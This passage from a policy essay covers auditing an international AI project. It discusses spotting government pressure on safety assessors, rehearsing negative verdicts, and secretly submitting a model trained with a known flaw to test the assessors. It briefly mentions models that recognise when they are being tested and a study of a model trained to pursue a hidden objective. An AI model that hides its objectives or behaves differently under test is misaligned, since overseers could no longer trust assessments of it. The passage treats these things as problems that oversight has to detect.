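A single sign should start an inquiry, but it doesn't prove that a government has interfered. If the five signs were independent and each had a 10% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there would be a 41% chance of at least one false alarm that year. Several signs appearing soon after the same negative verdict would be much more worrying.

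Drafts deserve particular attention because there will be more edits than verdicts. If edits were equally likely to make a finding harsher or milder, eight in a row would all make it milder by chance only once in 256 times. Auditors shouldn't treat such a run as proof of pressure, because edits to one document are rarely independent, but it would justify interviewing the people who made the edits.

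Governments can also learn to apply pressure without leaving these signs. A minister who knows that auditors read the drafts may phone the director before anyone has written a draft. Auditors should therefore interview assessors privately every year, and again when those assessors leave, and ask what they decided not to write.

### Rehearsing a negative finding

The members could also rehearse the whole procedure once a year. The technical body would write a negative verdict about an invented system and send it to all nine governments, the project's managers and the cleared legislators, who would all have to confirm that they had received it. The governments would debate an override, vote and draft their reasons, and the court would hold a short hearing. At the data centres, the operators would practise refusing an order to start the run, and each government would check that it could find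 its share of the key.

An exercise would reveal practical failures. A legislator's clearance may have expired, a government may have nobody who can read the finding, or two deadlines in the treaty may conflict. It is much better to discover these problems early than in the sixty days before a real vote.

Problems found in a rehearsal still have to be fixed. In October 2016 Britain rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. The government did not officially publish the report until October 2020, well into the COVID-19 pandemic. A joint project should send the results of each rehearsal to every member, name a person responsible for each repair, and set a date for checking it.

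A rehearsal can't show whether governments would obey a real verdict. In the payoff model, both the gain from scaling up and the loss to a rival are zero when the system doesn't exist, so even the most impatient government loses nothing by complying. AI evaluators have much the same problem with models that recognise a test. Members could learn a little more by including a realistic rival in the exercise and asking each government to argue as strongly as it can for an override, which would expose weak points in the treaty.

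It is safer to hide the exercise from the assessors than from governments. Hiding it from governments would make it more realistic, but a leak could frighten the public or prompt a rival to speed up. The project could secretly train a small model with a known flaw and submit it for an ordinary assessment. Researchers at Anthropic did something similar in 2025, when they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed had no access to the model's weights or training data.

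When a model contains a planted flaw, auditors would know what an honest finding should contain, which they almost never know in real cases. If the assessors missed the flaw, they might need better methods or more access. If they found it but the final report left it out, the auditors would know to examine what happened between the assessment and the report. A few people outside the technical body would have to know about the test so that they could end it before governments acted on the finding.
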